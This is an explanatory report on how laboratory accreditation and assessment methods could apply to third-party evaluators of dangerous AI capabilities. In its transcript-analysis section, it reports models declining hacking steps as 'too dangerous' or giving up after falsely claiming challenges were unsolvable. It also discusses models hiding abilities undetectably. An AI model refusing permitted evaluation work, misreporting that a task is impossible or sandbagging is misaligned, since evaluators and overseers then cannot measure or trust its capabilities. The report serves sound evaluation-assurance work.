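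Examiners can reach different results even when their tools are reliable. In a study published in 2021, Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital forensics examiners the same evidence file. The examiners differed considerably in what they found and how they interpreted it, and the background information they had received about the case influenced what they observed. A unit's accreditation for data recovery is weak evidence of how well its examiners judge the recovered data.

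### A valid method and a competent user

The same distinction is central to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the US president. The council examined methods for deciding whether two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets, bite marks or DNA, come from the same source. It did not review digital forensics.

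The council separated two requirements. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. Both are necessary because examiners can misapply a valid method, and their skill cannot make up for a method that nobody has shown to work. Foundational validity is narrower than construct validity, because the claims being tested, such as "the same gun fired both bullets", have an agreed meaning.

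The council wanted black-box studies for methods that depend on human judgement. In these studies, many examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. The council then took the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of false matches. One study had 22 false matches among 1,443 definite conclusions about bullets or cartridge cases from different guns, which gives an estimated rate of 1.5%, or 1 in 66, and an upper limit of 1 in 46.

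| Study | False matches among definite conclusions | Estimated rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The council accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but with a false-match rate probably higher than jurors would expect. It found that firearms comparison fell short because only one suitably designed study existed, and that bite-mark comparison was far from meeting the standard. Yet by 2014, 88% of publicly funded American crime laboratories held accreditation. The council said that accreditation, certification and proficiency tests could not replace evidence that a method is valid. It also doubted that existing proficiency tests were demanding enough, and quoted the head of a leading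 test supplier, who said that "easy tests are favored by the community".

The FBI and prosecutors objected that the council had overlooked relevant research and set arbitrary criteria for an acceptable study. The council invited critics to send further evidence, then kept its main conclusions in an addendum in January 2017. In 2021 the Department of Justice argued that examiners who compare patterns by eye are not measuring anything, so the rules of metrology do not apply to them. Even if this is right, laboratories still need error rates, and they can calculate them by counting wrong answers to yes-or-no questions.

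Later research supplied some of the missing evidence. A larger firearms study, published in 2023, found false-match rates of about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. Statisticians have criticised such studies for relying on volunteers, for missing responses and for their treatment of inconclusive answers. In the Ames study, examiners gave 735 inconclusive answers and 1,443 definite ones, of which 22 were wrong. Counting the inconclusive answers as correct gives an error rate of 22 ÷ 2,178, or 1%, and counting them as errors gives 35%. An AI evaluator that reports a false negative rate would likewise have to say how it counted inconclusive cases.

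### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI evaluators could adopt most of the procedures for controlling test software, and the planted-fault test suits them particularly well because the organiser can mark it without knowing any model's true ability. The organiser could give each evaluator a test package containing, say, ten deliberate faults, including an answer left in a log file, a target that never starts and a grader that accepts empty answers. An evaluator that found nine would have shown useful competence.

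AI evaluators would find it much harder to adopt traceability as security laboratories practice it. A security laboratory traces a test to a numbered requirement that a standards body wrote and the laboratory cannot change, but no comparable document exists for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could trace every problem to its own protocol, and an assessor could check this, but the evaluator would have written both the test and the reference. A national institute or standards body could help by publishing a threat specification that lists the steps an attacker must complete, the attacker's resources and the help that counts as dangerous. It would still need evidence that those steps represent the threat, and it could not safely publish some of them.

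In principle, the council's standard could apply to AI evaluations. A black-box study would give many evaluators the same set of models, some with a dangerous capability and some without, and count how often they missed the capability. Firearms researchers can produce as many known samples as they like by firing guns, but AI researchers have to train suitable models. The auditing game by Taylor and colleagues used such models, but with only one team of evaluators.

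The results would also go out of date sooner. An error rate for firearms examiners can stay useful for years because a gun barrel made in 2026 marks bullets in much the same way as one made in 2016. A detection rate measured on AI models built in 2026 would be only indirect evidence about models built in 2027.

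## How can accreditation keep up with methods that change every few months?

Every accredited laboratory has a schedule, the public list of tests its accreditation covers. The scope is usually fixed, meaning that each entry describes a particular test. European Accreditation's *Guideline for the Accreditation of Laboratories carrying out Genetic Testing* (2025) gives sample entries for laboratories that sequence DNA. A fixed entry can name the instrument, the chemical kit and the pipeline (the chain of programs that turns raw readings into a list of genetic variants), with version codes.

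A similar entry for an AI evaluator might read "share of 100 computer-security problems solved by a language model: problem set 3, scaffold 2.1, grader of 1 October 2026". If the evaluator moved to scaffold 2.2, it would keep its accreditation, but it could not present results from the new scaffold as accredited until the accreditation body had extended the evaluator's scope. UKAS's *Guidance for ISO 15189:2022 accredited medical laboratories* (2026), written for laboratories under the medical counterpart of ISO/IEC 17025, puts the normal lead time for an extension at about three months. If an evaluator changed its method every six weeks, each version would be two versions out of date by the time it was approved.

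Some fixed scopes allow more changes without a formal application. A medical laboratory can normally upgrade its pipeline without one, although UKAS is still likely to assess the upgrade. The laboratory normally has to apply if it adopts a completely new pipeline, adds a new type of sample or automates a manual step. An evaluator could therefore avoid some applications by keeping version numbers out of its schedule, but it would still have to apply whenever it replaced its scaffold or took on a new kind of task.

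### What a flexible scope lets a laboratory change

Testing laboratories had this problem long before AI evaluation. *The flexible scope of accreditation* (Steffen, 2002) noted that rigid scopes can stop them from responding quickly to customers. A flexible scope avoids the delay by letting a laboratory make changes within boundaries the accreditation body has already approved. ILAC's *Guidelines for describing Scope of Accreditation* (ILAC-G18, 2024) lists four things a testing laboratory might be free to vary.

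| What may vary | ILAC's example | Possible equivalent for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Material tested | Cadmium in vegetable products as well as fruit products | Models from another developer |
| Quantity measured | Other trace elements in food as well as cadmium | Tasks on breaking encryption as well as attacking websites |
| Performance of the method | A different measuring range or uncertainty | Longer tasks or more attempts |
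| Method | Ultrasonic testing of welds to another organisation's similar standard | A different scaffold that does the same job |

A laboratory may not use a flexible scope to introduce a new measurement principle. For example, Synnovis, which runs a laboratory at St Thomas' Hospital in London, limits one department's flexible scope to mass spectrometry, in which the department has already shown competence. An AI evaluator that wanted to add human uplift studies would need a separate assessment, because these studies measure what people achieve with a model's help.

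Accreditation bodies don't have to offer flexible scopes, but those in Europe that do must follow European Accreditation's *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2023), known as EA-2/15. Swedac, Sweden's accreditation body, issued the latest version of its own document on applying these rules in March 2026. Its *Information about the regulations* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the related areas.

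EA-2/15 requires the laboratory to have a documented process for designing a new or modified test, validating it and authorising its use, with named people responsible. The laboratory must also keep an up-to-date list of the tests it performs under the flexible scope, and show it to anyone who asks unless there is a good reason not to. If a customer requests a test that is within the scope's boundaries but not yet on the list, the laboratory must explain that it cannot issue an accredited report until it has completed the process.

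The accreditation body has to use real examples to check that the process works. It must also weigh the risks, including staff turnover and how well it knows the field. European Accreditation warns that people may not yet fully know what competence new and emerging activities require.

National bodies add their own checks. UKAS (2019) may start a new applicant on a fixed scope and add flexibility only after reviewing several examples of how the applicant handles changes. It may also ask for records of the first changes before the next scheduled visit. That policy, GEN 4, has been in its second edition since November 2024, according to UKAS's *All organisations*. In Ireland, INAB's *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024) allows a laboratory to apply for a flexible scope only after its first successful surveillance visit, and requires at least six months' notice.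 An AI evaluator could therefore expect to spend its first year or more on a fixed scope.

### Which changes require new validation

Under a flexible scope, a laboratory must still check the effect of every change to a validated method and revalidate where necessary, as clause 7.2.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires. But the laboratory itself decides whether its evidence is good enough, and the accreditation body reviews that decision later.

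INAB's *Minimum verification requirements for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2025) lists changes that require validation, such as new technology and significant changes to equipment, time or temperature. Verification is enough for a manufacturer's validated kit used as instructed, but the laboratory must still state the acceptance criteria in a plan.

Nobody has published such a classification for AI evaluations, but the same reasoning suggests the following.

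| Change | What it needs | What the evaluator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix in the code that draws charts | Nothing further | Record why the fix cannot change a score |
| Bug fix in the test machines or scoring code | Verification | Rerun the solution scripts and a frozen reference model |
| New tasks of the same kind | Verification | Confirm that each task can be solved, and test several older models on the old and new sets |
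| New version of the same scaffold | Verification, then revalidation if the score moves too far | Compare the two versions on the same models |
| Entirely new scaffold | Full revalidation | Repeat the precision, ruggedness and interference tests |
| New grader model | Revalidation of the grading | Measure its error rates on a new set of answers marked by experts |
| New generation of models to test | Revalidation of whatever depends on the model | Repeat the ruggedness test, check for saturation and remeasure the grader's error rates |

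The size of a code change does not reliably predict its effect. In the first joint testing exercise, a seemingly minor correction raised Singapore's mathematics score by more than 6 points. An evaluator that finds such a fault also has to consider whether its earlier reports were wrong.

Verification needs a numerical limit. Suppose the evaluator decided during validation that no small change may move the score by more than 3 points. Its frozen reference model has averaged 40 out of 100 over 12 monthly runs, with a standard deviation of 2. After a bug fix, five new runs average 40.8. The standard error of the difference is

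2 × √(1/12 + 1/5) ≈ 1.06 points

With 95% confidence, the increase is no more than 0.8 + 1.645 × 1.06, or about 2.5 points, so the fix passes. An average of 41.5 would have failed, because the increase could be as large as 3.2 points. At $10 per attempt, the five runs cost $5,000. If the reference model is much less capable than the models the evaluator normally tests, the check may miss faults that only affect long attempts.

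Small changes can also add up. If three successive updates each raised the score by 1.2 points, each might pass, but together they would raise it by 3.6 points. The evaluator should compare every new version with the version it originally validated, as well as with the previous one.

Some changes happen outside the laboratory. In its policy on genomic tests, UKAS (2025) expects brain-tumour laboratories to show that they know about changes to the classification software they use, which someone else maintains. European Accreditation wants an outside supplier of a pipeline to tell the laboratory about changes, revalidate the pipeline and confirm that it is still fit for purpose. An evaluator that uses a developer's hosted model as its grader would need either a similar agreement with the developer or a grader that runs on the evaluator's own servers.

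A new model generation can make a validation out of date even if the evaluator has changed nothing. The same thing happens in virus testing. A PCR test detects particular stretches of a virus's genetic material, and a mutation in one of them can stop the test from detecting that stretch. In late 2020, the Alpha variant of the coronavirus caused a widely used kit to miss one of its three targets. Laboratories could still find infections using the other two, but their original validation no longer described the test's performance on the virus that was spreading. Clause 7.2.2.2, read literally, covers only changes to the method, so evaluators would do better to treat a new model generation as a new type of sample.

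### What happened in genomic and virus testing

Genomic laboratories often add and revise tests. In *Accreditation options for genomic testing services*, UKAS acknowledged that submitting several extension applications a year took a lot of time and resources, and described a trial that gave some laboratories more freedom. In October 2025, UKAS replaced this informal "semi-flexible" approach with a formal policy.

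The policy requires each laboratory to define the limits of its competence, which UKAS then assesses. A laboratory accredited to detect DNA variants in blood disorders can add any other blood disorder if it keeps the same equipment, commercial kits and methods. To use them on solid tumours, it must apply for an extension, because UKAS has no evidence that its staff can interpret those results. By the same logic, an AI evaluator accredited for computer-security tasks could not move to virology questions just because the software is the same.

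Some tests can be accredited only under a flexible scope. When a laboratory designs a test to confirm one patient's variant, it can't validate the test in advance because it doesn't yet know what to look for. UKAS will not accredit this work unless the laboratory shows that it can manage a flexible scope. Laboratories whose validation records are missing or inadequate lose their flexible scope, but may be able to return to a fixed list.

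The new arrangements still depend on having enough assessors. In the bulletin accompanying the policy, UKAS (2025) asked laboratories to apply at least four months before their annual assessment if possible. It warned that it might have to refuse requests for an earlier date because it had too few technical assessors. Few people who understand language-model testing are likely to be available as assessors, so AI evaluators could face longer waits.

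Accreditation bodies also disagree about what they can safely leave to the laboratory. UKAS encourages flexible scopes for laboratories with many genomic tests, but INAB excludes this kind of DNA sequencing from flexible scopes "at present". INAB lets a laboratory add new strains of a virus as long as the technique doesn't change, but excludes PCR tests that the laboratory developed itself. UKAS likewise expects most changes to in-house PCR methods to need an extension application. This is a discouraging precedent for AI evaluators, who mostly develop their own methods.

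Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, has had trouble with the paperwork for flexible scopes. Its *Flexible scopes* announces simpler certificate annexes and standardised lists of test methods to reduce the effort for everyone involved. In Britain, SSAIB certifies companies that install fire alarms. When it issues a certificate under a flexible scope, it attaches a warning to customers that the certificate may be withdrawn if UKAS decides SSAIB should not have granted it.

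These accounts come from accreditation bodies and the organisations they accredit. They describe rules and workloads but do not compare how often laboratories with fixed scopes and those with flexible scopes make mistakes.

### A sample scope entry for an AI evaluator

The entry below adapts the columns of European Accreditation's sample entries to the 100 security problems.

| Part of the entry | Sample wording |
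|---|---|
| Items tested | Language models, and agents built on them, that can use a command line |
| Quantity measured | Share of computer-security tasks completed under a stated protocol |
| Technique | Automated attempts in an isolated environment, scored by a hidden string or an AI grader |
| Method | In-house methods validated under procedure V1, as shown in the evaluator's current list |
| May change without prior approval | Tasks within the listed types, scaffold, token budget, AI grader, connection to the model |
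| Needs an extension | Other subjects such as biology, human uplift studies, replacing expert graders with an AI grader |
| Not covered | Opinions, including any statement that a model lacks a capability |

Replacing expert graders with an AI grader requires an extension because both UKAS and INAB treat automating manual work as more than a routine change. The last row is based on INAB's flexible-scope policy, which does not cover opinions and interpretations.

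Suppose a developer gives the evaluator ten working days with an unreleased model. Under a fixed scope that lists methods by version number, the evaluator could report an accredited result only by using its listed method unchanged. A flexible scope helps more in some situations than in others.

If the listed method works, the evaluator confirms that the request is within the method's boundaries, runs the test and repeats the checks that depend on the model. It reports the result as accredited and states that the test falls within its flexible scope, as UKAS requires. The public list would give the method and version, but would not need to name the unreleased model.

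**The model has a new tool interface.** The evaluator writes an adapter to connect its scaffold to the model. An older reference model can't be used to verify the adapter if it doesn't support the new interface. The evaluator could instead compare a released model's scores on the old and new interfaces. If no released model works with both, the evaluator would have to rely on transcripts, which may not reveal a small loss of performance.

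The old scaffold limits the model's performance, so the evaluator builds a new one, and the score rises from 52 to 61. The new scaffold requires full revalidation, which cannot be finished in time because Eurachem's 11-day precision study alone would take longer than the engagement. INAB lets a laboratory validate a method while it is already testing with it, provided it finishes validating before it issues the report. But the report might then arrive after the developer had released the model.

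In this last case, the evaluator's best option is probably to report both scores: 52 as accredited, and 61 as outside the accreditation. Readers could easily be misled, because the accredited score would understate the danger. If the developer's contract or a regulator accepted only accredited results, the evaluator would also have a reason not to improve its scaffold during the engagement. Evaluators can reduce this problem by validating new scaffolds on released models between engagements. The protocol can also include validated rules for adapting the scaffold, so that limited adaptation no longer counts as a change of method.

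### Process certified, or check removed?

European Accreditation defends flexible scopes by distinguishing between listing the tests a laboratory can do and recognising its ability to apply its knowledge to new ones. A laboratory must first demonstrate a working design process, and European Accreditation's members must then accept the resulting reports as no less reliable than those from fixed scopes. In Ireland, laboratories submit a list of changes before each annual visit, and INAB assesses the changes before adding them to the fixed scope. If a laboratory's controls fail, UKAS can suspend all its accredited work and make it write to every affected customer.

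However, the accreditation body sees the evidence only after customers have used the results. A correction helps a water company that can retest its supply, but it is less useful if a developer has already released a model, and close to useless if the model's parameters are public. The delay also matters more in AI because a change made just after an annual visit might go unexamined for a year, and developers may release several newer models in that time.

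Sampling limits what the later review can find. If an evaluator makes 20 changes in a year and the assessor examines the records of five, the assessor has a 25% chance of seeing any one badly validated change. If four changes were badly validated, the chance of seeing at least one is 72%. A flexible-scope assessment is therefore reasonable evidence about an evaluator's general habits but weak evidence about the method behind any one report.

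Whether a flexible scope is enough depends on how easily an assessor can tell a good validation from a bad one. A genomic laboratory can run a new pipeline on DNA samples with known variants and count its errors, and the assessor can check the count. An AI evaluator's validation file for a new scaffold would show that the scores are stable, and perhaps higher than before, but not how close they come to what a capable user could obtain. A flexible scope would leave the evaluator to judge that gap, which is what outsiders find hardest to check.

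An accreditation body could reasonably start with narrower boundaries than those in the sample entry. It could let the evaluator change tasks, fix bugs and update versions as long as the score on the reference model stayed within the agreed limit, but require prior approval for new scaffolds and graders until the evaluator had built up a track record. Under this arrangement, if UKAS's normal lead time applied, the evaluator would have to wait about three months before it could report results from a better scaffold as accredited.

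## What could an assessor check at an AI evaluator?

Assessors judge an evaluator by what they observe and the evidence they request, whether its scope is fixed or flexible. UKAS lists its assessors' techniques as reviewing documents, examining records remotely, interviewing staff, visiting the main office and other key sites, and watching the work being done. *Assessment and Audit Performance Techniques*, published by ANSI, which coordinates American standards, also covers sampling and collecting objective evidence. An assessor can use all these techniques without knowing the right answer to any test.

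Assessors often do a vertical assessment, in which they pick one finished report and trace everything in it back to the original records. Suppose an evaluator reported that a model solved 52% of 100 computer-security tasks, ±11 points, under protocol 7. The developer treats a model as dangerous at 60%. The evaluator ran every task five times, so there should be 500 logs, 260 of them showing a success.

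The assessor should choose which report to check, because an evaluator would offer its best one. A small random sample can easily miss faulty reports, so Kalkar and colleagues would also select evaluations that have serious consequences and those that have drawn credible complaints.

### From the report back to the records

Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep enough information to repeat the work under conditions close to the original, along with the names of the people responsible. For the example report, the assessor would look for these records:

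| Part of the report | Evidence | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Version identifier stored with each response | The evaluator tested more than one version, or not the one it named |
| Protocol 7 | Code version and settings stored with each run | Somebody changed the scaffold halfway through |
| 52% | All 500 logs, and the scoring code to run on them again | Missing attempts or a scoring error |
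| ±11 points | The uncertainty budget and the data behind each component | A component that the evaluator forgot or guessed |
| The AI grader's marks | Experts' marks on the same answers, made without seeing the grader's | A grader that is too lenient or too strict |
| The signature | Training and authorisation records | An unqualified person ran the test or approved the report |

An assessor could count the logs, a simple check that can expose a large error. For example, 260 successes in 500 attempts is a score of 52%, but if staff discarded 100 of the failed attempts as technical faults, the score would rise to 65%. The assessor would ask who decided that an attempt was faulty and whether that person already knew the result.

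An assessor cannot tell from the evaluator's files whether the developer released the same model it submitted for testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the things an auditor should check, but the check requires evidence from the developer.

### What the evaluator decided before the test

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan before testing begins, identifying the question, the system version, the intended use, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator would record and justify later changes, and its report would separate the planned tests from any later exploration. An assessor needs a dated copy of the plan that the evaluator could not have edited later, such as one held by an outside body. Without that copy, an evaluator could try several definitions of success and report the one with the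 most convenient score.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template for randomised trials that an assessor could use to check whether a claim is specific enough. It has blanks for the task or population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison, the study period and the scope beyond which the claim needs more evidence. An equivalent for capability tests might be: "Under [protocol], [model version] solved [share and uncertainty] of [tasks] between [dates]; claims about [other tasks, users or protocols] require additional evidence." If a claim can't be put in such a form, as with "The model cannot help hackers", the researchers have probably claimed too much.

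The assessor can check from the logs whether the evaluator kept its tuning tasks separate from the final ones. The evaluator should have recorded when it fixed the final configuration. The assessor searches every earlier log for the names and hidden strings of the 100 final tasks, and looks up who had permission to open the files for those tasks. A match in the logs suggests the evaluator chose its prompt using the final tasks.

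The record of elicitation is harder to check because the evaluator writes it, but an assessor can check it independently against the computing provider's bill. Suppose the record lists 20 configurations, each tried once on 50 tuning tasks, followed by a final run of 500 attempts. That makes 1,500 attempts, or $15,000 at $10 each. If the provider charged $21,000, about 600 attempts are missing from the record. That is enough for another complete run of the final test, which the evaluator may have left out because it disliked the result.

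Interviews can fill gaps in the records. For example, the assessor could ask the engineer who tuned the scaffold what she would have tried with another week. If she names promising changes, the report should have mentioned them, because readers may otherwise assume that the evaluator had none left to try.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did during an attempt. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that government and outside evaluators can use to analyse large numbers of transcripts. The team included staff from AISI, CAISI and METR. In their worked example, models made ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark and scored unexpectedly low. Reading the transcripts of some failed attempts showed that this was partly because models had declined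 key steps as "too dangerous", stopped halfway, or given up after claiming that a challenge was unsolvable.

A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these refusals, so the team had an AI model classify whole transcripts. They compared this scanner with human labels on 400 transcripts. Its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998, where 1 would mean it flagged every refusal and nothing else. It also chose the right one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, 99.0% of the time.

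An assessor would still have questions about that result. One of the researchers supplied the labels, and the team justified this by saying that refusals are fairly objective. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives the score for Sonnet 4, so readers cannot tell which model the figures describe. This matters because the team advises validating a scanner again whenever its model changes.

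Dubois and colleagues tell evaluators to review transcripts that a scanner did not flag as well as those it did. Suppose the evaluator's scanner flagged 40 refusals among the 500 attempts, all of them correctly. The assessor reads 60 of the other 460 and finds three more, or 5%. This implies about 23 missed refusals in total, although with such a small sample the number could be anywhere from 5 to 64. If refusals were spread evenly across the tasks, the model's score without them would be

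52 ÷ (1 − 63/500) ≈ 59.5%

instead of the 56.5% that the evaluator would have calculated from its 40 refusals. A gap of 3.5 points below the danger threshold has shrunk to half a point.

Assessors have time to read only a few dozen transcripts, so they should choose them deliberately. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that ran into a token limit or tool error, tasks whose results varied widely between attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Some random transcripts are also worth including, since an evaluator could predict the other choices.

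Transcripts can reveal faults in the tasks as well as in the model's behaviour. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for those on which better agents did relatively worse. AI judges then reviewed the logs, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

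- In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

The researchers then removed these tasks and calculated how often 13 agents would succeed at a task five times out of five. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents achieved this on the faulty tasks less than 2% of the time, so nearly all of the increase came from dropping tasks they could hardly pass. The search started from tasks with low scores, so it probably missed some faults where a wrong answer counted as correct.

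An assessor who could recognise the fault could have found the problem with a small sample. Five tasks drawn at random from those 50 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one faulty task. Kirgis and colleagues also list a scoring bug in METR's task suite that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even experienced evaluators need this check.

Critics object that AI judges make errors and so need evaluating themselves, and that reading million-token transcripts is expensive. They argue that an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to run more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely yields more information than additional runs. The τ-Bench case supports their second reply, because repeating the 25 faulty tasks would only have given a more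 precise estimate of the wrong score.

### Watching a run and repeating one

Some failures leave little trace in the records, so the assessor also watches staff run part of a test. The assessor checks how staff handle a crashed test machine, because the score will be too high if they restart an attempt only when the model was doing badly. The assessor also checks whether staff follow the written protocol or a private checklist that has replaced it. Staff may be more careful than usual with an assessor in the room, and the assessor can't learn much about the score from an afternoon's attempts.

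An assessor could rerun a sample of the tasks to check whether the evaluator's records are complete enough to reproduce the result. Making five new attempts at each of 20 of the 100 tasks would cost about $1,000 at $10 an attempt. If the model has an even chance of solving a quarter of those 20 tasks and always solves or always fails the rest, two runs with the same setup will typically differ by about 3.5 points. A gap of more than 7 points would need an explanation, such as an unrecorded setting.

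By the time of the assessment, the developer may have withdrawn the model, or the evaluator's access may have ended. In that case the assessor can have the evaluator repeat the evaluation on the frozen open-weight model it uses as a reference. A successful repeat shows only that the protocol gives a consistent score.

### Testing the evaluator itself

With the evaluator's agreement, an assessor could plant faults in a copy of the test package, as NVLAP does with products for security laboratories, and ask staff to run their normal checks. If staff miss a fault such as a target that never starts, they may not be using the evaluator's written checking procedure.

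Blind positive controls test more of the evaluator's work, including its elicitation. Someone submits a model with a confirmed hidden ability as an ordinary job, and the evaluator reports on it without knowing it is a test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including simulated cases in evaluators' routine work where feasible, to find out whether people perform as well there as they do when they know they are being tested.

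A scheme like this would need a supply of suitable models and developers willing to submit them under their own names, because an evaluator would be suspicious of a model from an unknown company. It would also take many rounds to reach a firm conclusion. An evaluator that misses 30% of such models has a 49% chance of detecting both controls in a year with two, but less than a 3% chance of detecting ten in a row.

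### Access, deadlines and pressure

According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers have reportedly withheld details about their models and demanded very short turnaround times. An evaluator should therefore report which parts passed, which failed and which it could not assess for lack of information. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. To check the evaluator's report, the assessor needs the contract, the evaluator's access requests and the developer's replies. If the evaluator reports a ten-day test and the logs cover only six days, the assessor should ask what happened on the other four.

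Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. These labels could stop readers from treating a brief test with limited access as equal to a long one with much fuller access, if assessors confirm that the evaluator chose the right level.

Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep identifying risks to its impartiality. Desai describes a case in which an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability and the developer disputes it or presses for a narrower scope. In such a case, an assessor can compare the first draft with the issued report and read the correspondence sent between the two versions. Desai also questions the objectivity of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. An assessor could discover that earlier work from contracts and invoices.

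Other pressures may leave no documents. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 cannot deal with a developer's control over future access. An evaluator who fears that a harsh report will end its access may soften the report without being asked. An assessor can add job offers to the interests that staff must declare, but has no record to inspect for the fear of losing access. Changing how evaluators are chosen and paid would do more to reduce that fear.

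### Which checks are possible today

The evaluator can supply the evidence for most of these checks. Some need other organisations to agree to help, and a few need evidence that nobody could produce.

| Check | What the assessor needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible now** | | |
| Claim and measurand fixed in advance | Dated plan and list of changes | Evaluator |
| Tuning and final tasks kept apart | Logs, file permissions, date of the final configuration | Evaluator |
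| Elicitation effort recorded honestly | List of configurations, and the computing bill | Evaluator and its provider |
| Transcripts support the score | All logs, including the evaluator's scanner results | Evaluator |
| Grader agrees with humans | Expert marks on the new model's answers | Evaluator |
| Uncertainty stated correctly | Budget and underlying data | Evaluator |
| Staff catch planted faults | A copy of the test package | Evaluator and assessor |
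| Limits of access and time disclosed | Contract, requests and replies | Evaluator |
| **Needs shared infrastructure** | | |
| Tested model is the released one | A confirmed fingerprint of both | Developer |
| Result repeats months later | Continued access to the old version | Developer |
| Scanner works on other evaluators' logs | A shared set of labelled transcripts | Government institutes |
| Evaluator detects hidden abilities | Blind positive controls | Government institutes and developers |
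| **No assessor can make** | | |
| Elicitation was exhaustive | Every prompt, tool and scaffold that could have worked | Nobody |
| The model was not holding back undetectably | Proof that no ability is hidden | Nobody |

The last group concerns the limit of the model's ability. An assessor can establish that the evaluator tried 20 configurations, spent $15,000 and followed the plan. The assessor could also judge whether this effort was reasonable by comparing it with that of other evaluators, or with a minimum that a standards body might set. That judgement concerns the evaluator's conduct, and its report should not present a favourable one as evidence that the model has no further ability.

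The table leaves out construct validity. An assessor can check that specialists reviewed the evidence for it, but would need research from outside the evaluator to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

### Accredit under ISO/IEC 17025 now

Supporters of accreditation can point out that the first group in the table is long. The standard exists, accreditation bodies know how to apply it, and regular visits would force evaluators to keep complete logs and plans. In Europe, the *Position Statement* from interface, a technology policy think tank, asks the AI Office for a clear accreditation scheme for its network of evaluators. It argues that such a scheme would ensure competence, independence and integrity, and make developers more willing to share information. This argument does not depend on using ISO/IEC 17025.

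The main difficulty is that assessors have no agreed benchmark for how much validation is enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a Delphi process, still under way, that uses several rounds of questions to find out which evaluation standards experts agree on. If accreditation began before experts agreed, evaluators could seek accreditation for the tests that are easiest to validate, such as fixed sets of multiple-choice questions, and advertise it alongside their work on dangerous capabilities.

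This risk is smaller if the scope excludes any statement about missing capabilities, as the sample entry for an AI evaluator does, but the customer would still have to read the scope.

### Designate in stages

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designating body first check what it can already verify, which is technical skill, knowledge of the subject, and documented quality management, scaled to the evaluator's size. It would also require validated methods as they become available. Designation would cover defined kinds of work, so an organisation designated to assess AI tutors in schools could not use that status to test hacking ability. The body would review finished work and mark it as accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. After serious or repeated failures, an evaluator would receive no new assignments and could lose its designation.

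The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, favours a similar order. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) calls for evaluation practice and tools to advance in parallel with longer-term standards. One private scheme already accredits auditors in steps. Sensiba, an audit firm, announced its provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, while a witnessed audit was still under way.

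A drawback of staging is that evaluators gain official standing before they have validated their methods. The later stages may also be delayed, as accreditation was for many British digital forensics units. It would help if designation expired after two years unless the evaluator had shown that a method worked, because an evaluator that delayed would then lose its status.

### Treat the work as inspection or as checking claims

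According to a summary by the Slovenian standards institute (SIST, 2018), the standard for accreditation bodies lists testing separately from inspection and from validation and verification.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, in which a qualified person examines something and judges whether it meets requirements, which may be quite general. In Britain, UKAS uses it for crime scene examination. Inspection suits red-teaming because no two sessions are alike. It also fits the need for somebody to interpret the scores, the transcripts and the threat together.

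However, calling the result a judgement does not make it reliable, as bite-mark analysis showed. An inspection body for AI would still need to know how often its experts miss a dangerous model, and the measurements they relied on would need uncertainty estimates.

ISO/IEC 17029 covers bodies that check other organisations' claims, such as a company's statement of its greenhouse gas emissions. In this standard, "verification" means confirming that a claim about past events is true, and "validation" means confirming that a claim about the future is plausible. Both terms have different meanings when applied to a laboratory's methods. If an AI developer claimed that its model cannot carry out an attack on a company network, the body would examine the evidence for that claim.

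*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that existing assurance practice already provides a structure for assuring AI. That structure separates the party responsible for what is being assessed, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who gives assurance and the people who rely on the report. This arrangement fits safety cases well and makes clear who is responsible for what, although in AI one organisation may fill several of these roles.

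The weakness is that a developer may write the claim it wants checked. It could claim that the model scored below 60% under protocol 7, get this confirmed, and let the public infer that the model is safe. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the claim. The body checking the claim would then have to decide whether the evidence supported it, and would face the same unanswered questions about elicitation that a laboratory faces.

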